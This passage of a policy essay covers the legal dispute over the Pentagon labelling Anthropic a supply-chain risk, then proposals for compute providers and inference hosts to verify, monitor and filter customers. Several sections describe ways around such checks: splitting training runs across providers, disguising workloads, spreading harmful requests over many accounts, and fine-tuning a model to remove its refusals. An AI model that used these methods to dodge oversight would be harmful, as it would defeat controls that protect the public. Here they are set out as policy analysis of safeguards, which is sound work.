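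The cloud companies that resell Claude had even more at stake, because they also sell computing to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have stopped Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic or selling Claude even to customers outside the military. Lin called this a "secondary boycott" and held that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose it. Amazon kept selling Claude to those customers and has since added newer Claude models to Bedrock. Four technology trade groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Under the narrower designation, a cloud company mainly has to keep Claude out of the services it provides for Pentagon work.

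### The California ruling

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions without that criticism, and Lin held that it had not proved this.

She relied partly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in the memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's conduct also suggested that officials did not truly fear sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." The government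 kept discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model.

The government's technical evidence was also weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, or read what the military asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

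Lin also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting against the company. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier instead of buying Claude.

### Control as a risk in itself

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the other designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

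Katsas based his argument on the words "any person" and "manipulate" in Section 4713. Since the law covers any person, the supplier need not be an enemy. He also read "manipulate" to require no bad motive. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so it shapes the product in a way that can deny the military a function it wants. Katsas accepted that the company meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

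Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch". Katsas answered that the Pentagon will need newer models and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". With each new version, Anthropic can again decide what Claude will refuse.

The majority also cited Claude's refusal of some tasks for government users and an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the model's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Lin had found similar evidence unpersuasive. The refusals she examined came from the commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control was using, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

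Katsas is right about the technology. Whoever trains a model influences how it behaves in situations nobody thought to test, and a customer can't remove that influence by reading the contract. At the oral argument in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of every developer's models, including those from OpenAI and Google, and both companies also train their models to refuse some requests.

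Signing the Pentagon's contract would not have removed the risk either. The government told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. The best reply is that a buyer can learn something from a refusal about how a supplier will use its influence. That is a sensible reason to prefer a different supplier, but a weaker reason to apply the "supply-chain risk" label, which more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

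On free speech, the majority reasoned from the sequence of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. Hegseth acted only when the company rejected the contract term, according to the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same dates. The timing can't show whether Hegseth was responding to the refusal or to public criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 contained both.

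The size of the penalty is better evidence for Lin's finding about the measures she reviewed. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth would forbid a contractor to use it for payroll. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which a contract dispute could more plausibly explain.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

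Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Katsas had misread the statute. In the statute, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean something similarly deceptive. On her reading, the law does not cover a company that openly states its restrictions and enforces them. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

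Henderson's reading is more convincing. Under the majority's reading, any supplier of software with a built-in safety limit could be a supply chain risk if the Pentagon disliked the limit. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The phrase "any person" does support Katsas, since it is broader than "an adversary", which Congress had used in the older law, and Congress chose the broader wording in 2018.

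On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. These cases are suggestive, but the sample is small.

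### If vendors may limit a government

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the think tank America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court. He argues against such limits in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he argues that the military can't make plans that depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool. He adds that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but can't remove Amodei.

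This argument is strongest when the government has no other supplier. The Pentagon had others and moved most of its classified work to them within about six months, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Anthropic could withhold only its own product, so Hegseth's complaint that it wanted "veto power" over military operations was exaggerated. But if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, a handful of executives would be setting military policy.

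Anthropic's two limits also deserve different degrees of deference. The company knows more than the Pentagon about when Claude makes mistakes, so its warning about autonomous weapons resembles an engine maker's refusal to certify an engine for a certain altitude. Its objection to surveillance is more political. Congress should decide whether the law protects Americans well enough, although a company can still decline to take part.

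### If they may not

A contract that allows every lawful use leaves the government to interpret the law, and it often interprets surveillance law in secret. If suppliers can't refuse, the remaining checks are legislators, judges and officials willing to object, some of whom may never learn that a surveillance program exists.

Anthropic's limits existed only in writing. The company could not filter or read the Pentagon's prompts, and Claude Gov's only monitoring tool recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see. The limits could not have stopped a secret program, though they might have given a reluctant officer a rule to cite, or given Anthropic a reason to withhold the next model if a violation became public.

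Training Claude to refuse such work would have been a more effective check, but under the majority's reasoning it would also have made Claude a greater supply chain risk. A developer that wants to keep its government business therefore has an incentive to write limits it can't enforce, or none.

A large company can usually bear the loss of a contract, as Microsoft did when it refused some services to an Israeli military unit. A designation that frightens away unrelated customers is much harder to bear, and a smaller developer might agree to anything to avoid one. Letting each side walk away would protect most of what both want. The Pentagon could insist on its terms and buy elsewhere, and the supplier could refuse without losing business unrelated to defense. If the Pentagon also needed to keep the refused product out of a contractor's work, it could write that requirement into the contractor's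 contract.

Congress could also write either limit into law. A statutory ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Inspectors with security clearances could also check compliance in ways that Anthropic could not.

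## Proposals to make compute providers check and police their customers

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers, the companies that rent out AI hardware, should have legal duties to keep records on their largest customers, check what those customers are doing, and cut off the ones that break the rules. This is nearly the opposite of what the Pentagon wanted, which was a supplier that would serve every lawful use and leave the judgment to the customer. Banks already have similar duties to identify their customers and act against suspicious payments. Airlines also check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board.

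There are practical reasons to choose compute providers for this role. Few companies own data centers large enough to train a leading model, and each typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator would have few firms to deal with. A provider can also count its chips and withhold them. Without information from providers, regulators mostly depend on what AI developers report about themselves.

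### Four jobs for a hardware company

A provider's first job is to protect its customers' model weights and data, which it does with locks, firewalls and up-to-date software. Heim and colleagues judge that these measures, combined with good practice by the customer, stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a government. They want stricter standards for data centers that can train the most capable models.

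Record-keeping means storing basic facts about who rented which hardware and for how long. Providers already do this to bill customers. If an AI system later caused damage, investigators could use the records to find out who ran it.

Verification would require the provider to actively confirm a customer's identity and compare the customer's description of its work with the provider's own measurements. If a customer said it was training several small models but the measurements suggested a single large one, the provider would ask for an explanation and tell the regulator if the answer was unsatisfactory. For less risky work, spot checks might be enough, much as tax authorities audit only some returns.

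The last job is enforcement. A provider could slow or pause a customer's work, or close the account. The law could also bar providers from renting out hardware above a certain scale until the customer proves it has notified the government.

Security and record-keeping are compatible with neutrality, and telephone companies have long done both. Verification and enforcement would require providers to give up neutrality toward content, but they could still treat customers neutrally if the law set the rules and every provider applied them alike. That would be an improvement on Cloudflare's removal of the Daily Stormer, which one executive decided on alone.

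### How a bill can reveal a training run

A provider can use a customer's invoice to estimate whether the customer could have trained a very large model, without opening the customer's files. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. The chips could perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations at full speed, or about 3.1 × 10^25 at 40 percent of full speed. Both totals exceed the 10^25 operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", so the customer could have trained such a model. A customer with 1,000 of the same chips could not have reached the threshold in that time even at full speed, so the provider could rule that customer out from the invoice alone.

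The invoice doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones, or answered users' questions. To find out, the provider can measure how the hardware is used. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange data with each other in regular patterns, and send or receive little over the internet. A model that serves the public receives requests and sends answers all day. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and found that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

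Software can sort computing jobs using hardware measurements. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program trained on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data center. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error could mean a false report to a regulator.

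A customer could try to hide a training run by splitting it among several providers, as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. The customer could also disguise the run, though this would probably slow it down. Regulators could counter splitting by requiring all providers to report in the same form, so that someone could add up a customer's computing use across providers.

These methods are promising for enforcing limits on training, but they do little to detect misuse, because a model teaching algebra and one writing fraudulent emails can look the same to an outside observer.

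### Know-your-customer rules in the United States

The U.S. government began pursuing identity checks for cloud customers before ChatGPT was released. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose "know your customer" rules for companies that rent out computing, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rules were meant to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. President Biden's 2023 AI order added a concern about foreigners training dangerous models.

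The Commerce Department combined the two in January 2024 in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers. According to the National Law Review, they would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to identify anyone who exercised substantial control over a customer or owned at least a quarter of it.

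Cloud companies would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this duty would have applied if a company knew of such a transaction or was aware of a high probability of one. Commerce could then have blocked certain customers or set conditions on their use, according to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*.

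In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal but argued that "multiple deficiencies" would make the measures ineffective. One difficulty is that a company can't tell which of its customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would probably lead it to collect Americans' documents too.

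No final rule appears to have followed the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The Biden order that called for the reports on training is no longer in force.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Since 2009 the bureau had held that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in, say, Malaysia. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)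 that the rule materially narrows that exemption but does not abolish it.

Since November 19, suppliers have needed a license to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers computing for foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Data centers that already served such companies have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

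The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 16,000, so roughly 750 reach the limit. That is far too few to train a leading model quickly, but enough to run dozens of copies of an open-weight model as large as GLM-5.3, so the rule can affect inference as well as training. But a data center only has to know who owns its customers and how much computing each customer gets, not what customers ask a model to do.

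### What carries over from training to inference

Several tools that regulators have considered for training also work for inference, according to Ansari, but not equally well.

| Tool | How well it transfers to inference |
|---|---|
| Counting the computing a customer uses | Almost unchanged, since providers already count tokens for each request |
| Checking customers' identity | Possible, but requests are far more numerous, and software sends many of them |
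| Licensing access | Well, since providers already grant access by account and project |
| Classifying the type of work | Feasible in two or three years, for some models |
| Measuring electricity use | No provider offers it for individual requests |

The fourth tool relies on the fact that many large models contain groups of weights called experts, only a few of which process each token. A log of which experts were active could show whether a customer was mostly writing code or looking up facts. The models generate this information internally, but none of the big providers in Ansari's study gives customers access to it.

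Any measure that relies on detecting large amounts of computing will become less effective over time. Ansari reports that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of skill falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, matching the skill of a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years, far below the AI Act's threshold. A developer can also train a smaller model and let it reason for longer before it answers, which moves much of the computing from training to inference. The European and American thresholds that Ansari reviews count only training, so they would not cover the computing moved to inference.

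How well the tools work also depends on whom they are meant to stop. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 inference measures adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against a state-level user. The measures that work against users with few resources include filters and rate limits. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because most rely on the host's honest cooperation.

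A law that required only "a filter" would also leave many details undecided. An app that uses AWS, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already has to meet four different standards. AWS sells a filter that customers configure, and OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers can call before or after the model answers. Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers, while Google lets customers choose among several blocking levels for four categories of harm.

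### When a European host becomes a provider

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of this. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A host that only runs another company's model does not take on these duties, but one that sells its own chatbot in Europe is the provider of that chatbot and must make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

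Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a host becomes a model's provider if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The host is then responsible only for the modification.

Few hosts will ever come close to using enough compute to meet this test. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a host fine-tunes it on 100 million to remove its refusals. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the host uses about one hundred-thousandth of the original compute. Compressing the weights may require no training at all. The test works well for deciding who has built a substantially new model, but it misses small changes that matter for safety. A better trigger would also count any change meant to remove safeguards, whatever its size.

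Ansari cites a critic who finds that the act leaves responsibility for harm that occurs once a model is in use largely unresolved. An EU government that wanted hosts to screen every prompt would also have to consider the Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring duties, though it is uncertain whether that ban protects inference customers.

### A hundred harmful requests in ten million

Suppose a government required screening, and a provider handled 10 million requests a day, of which 100 were seriously harmful. A filter that caught 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones would flag 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones a day, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. If each flag took two minutes to review, the provider would need more than 400 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading innocent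 people's prompts.

The filter can still be useful, because the harm from a false flag depends on what the provider does with it. If the provider only refuses to answer, one harmless request in a hundred fails, and many users will reword the request and move on. If the provider reports every flag to the police, it makes 100,000 false accusations a day. For even half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 100,000.

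Misuse is much easier to find when providers review accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and five of those accounts each send 20 harmful requests. An ordinary account will get about one false flag a day, while those five will get about 20 flags each. The provider can therefore have people review only the accounts that collect several flags.

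| Flags in one day that trigger a review | Harmful accounts found | Harmless accounts reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | About 63,000 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | About 340 |
| 7 | 5 of 5 | About 7 |
| 10 | 5 of 5 | About one every four months |

False flags concentrate on certain accounts, whereas these results assume they fall at random. A security team that pastes attack code into its prompts, as Hugging Face did, or a doctor who asks about overdoses will trigger the filter repeatedly. If 100 such accounts each had a fifth of their requests flagged, nearly all of them would reach ten flags every day, and reviewers would see about 20 innocent specialists for every criminal. Reviewers could handle 105 accounts a day, and could clear each specialist once and remember the decision, but automatic suspension would block the people with the best reasons to ask.

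Criminals can also avoid review by spreading their 100 harmful requests over 100 accounts, so that each account gets only about two flags. Identity checks make it harder for one person to open 100 accounts, which is the best argument for using them in inference. Apps, by contrast, put many users behind one account. A travel app that sends a million harmless requests a day will collect about 10,000 false flags, so the provider has to look at the rate of flags rather than the number, or ask the app to label each user with a code.

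After a review, a provider has choices short of closing the account. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes restrictions for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. A developer can block particular users, limit how often they use the model, remove a feature, forbid a type of use or, in the worst case, shut the model down. In one scenario, people use a model to campaign against a small country's government. The developer lowers the hourly usage limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then spends months identifying the culprits. O'Brien and colleagues concede that such restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models.

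### Private inference, and filters that nobody can look behind

All this assumes that the provider can read prompts. In private inference, the customer encrypts a prompt so that only a protected section of the provider's hardware can decrypt it. The provider's staff can't see inside that section while it is running.

The customer needs a way to check that the protected machine runs software that does what the provider claims. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint, a short string computed from the finished program that changes if anyone alters the program. When the machine starts, the hardware computes the fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a certificate containing that fingerprint. The customer's software compares it with the published one and sends the prompt only if they match. Miller explains that public logs can preserve the certificates, so auditors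 can later check what ran on a given day.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published white papers on private inference, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing the technique. Neither company offered it to customers when Ansari reviewed their product documentation in May.

A provider that can't read prompts can still enforce some rules by checking identities, limiting the number of requests and closing accounts. It can also put a filter inside the protected machine, between the program that decrypts the prompt and the model. The filter reads each prompt, blocks the ones that break the rules and keeps no copies, and no employee sees the prompts. The certificate can prove that the promised filter is running and that nothing else is reading the prompts, which gives customers and regulators better evidence than they have now.

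Account-level review is harder to preserve. The filter could report only how many flags each account collected that day, which would reveal little about what customers wrote. But the provider could not tell the criminal from the doctor without reading their prompts. It could ask customers to disclose the flagged prompts and suspend anyone who refused. Or the code could release flagged prompts to reviewers after a set number of flags. Customers would know that rule in advance, but their flagged prompts would stay private only until they reached that number.

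The provider must also decide how much of the filter to disclose. If it publishes the whole filter, attackers can test prompts on a copy until one gets through. If it publishes only the fingerprint, customers can confirm that the filter hasn't changed but not what it looks for. A government could order the provider to add political topics to a secret filter, and customers would see only a new fingerprint. A reasonable compromise would be to let an independent auditor inspect the filter but not publish it.

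The technique also depends on the security of the software inside the machine, because a certificate shows only which code is running. Miller describes a small host that left administrative controls without a password. He also found that four volunteer reviews of one service, including his own, had missed the same flaw. Much of this software has had only one professional audit.

The same hardware could eventually help regulators. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use it to prove facts about its work, such as which data it trained a model on, without revealing anything else. A host could also prove that it serves the genuine weights. Ansari expects protected hardware to be ready for large-scale inference within two or three years. A purely mathematical proof that a model produced a given answer would need no special hardware, but computing one for a leading model is still far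 too slow and expensive.

### The price of checking everyone

Identity checks and stored prompts each put customers at risk, and combining them increases the risk. A stolen list that shows who asked about bankruptcy, an abortion or leaving a violent husband could ruin lives. The Dragos findings show that thieves already collect prompts. Governments can also demand stored records for purposes the provider never intended. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to reporting bank transactions, and that existing privacy law doesn't settle whether regulators may require it.

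Heim and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their scheme covers only companies whose computing jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. These companies have trade secrets to protect, but no personal privacy. Their argument doesn't directly apply to inference, where the customers include millions of ordinary people. A law could account for this difference by requiring identity checks and usage records for large customers, and leaving the screening of prompts to automated filters that store nothing unless an account is flagged many times.

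Small hosts would struggle with the cost. Suppose that checking identities, running filters and employing reviewers costs at least $500,000 a year. A host with $2 million in revenue would spend 25% of it on compliance, while one with $2 billion would spend 0.025%. Many small hosts would close or sell to a larger company. Customers would then lose some of the competition that keeps prices low, and would have fewer alternatives if a host unfairly refused them. Exempting small hosts would avoid this but show abusers which hosts to use.

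The largest compute providers also have commercial ties to AI developers. Microsoft has long been a partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are partners of Anthropic. Checking customers would show these providers how much computing their partners' rivals use and when a rival has started a large training run. If they also enforced the rules, they could delay that run. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited because the scheme would cover so few companies, but those few have the most to gain from watching each other. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring providers to report this information directly to the government and keep it from their own AI teams. It could also let customers appeal before a provider cuts them off, except in an emergency.

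Small hosts could share a service that verifies each customer once and issues a credential every host accepts, so that no host needs to see the customer's passport. This would lower costs and make it harder for one person to open 100 accounts. But a wrongful rejection would shut a customer out of every host at once, so the service would need the notice and appeal that Sitaraman wants for other kinds of deplatforming.
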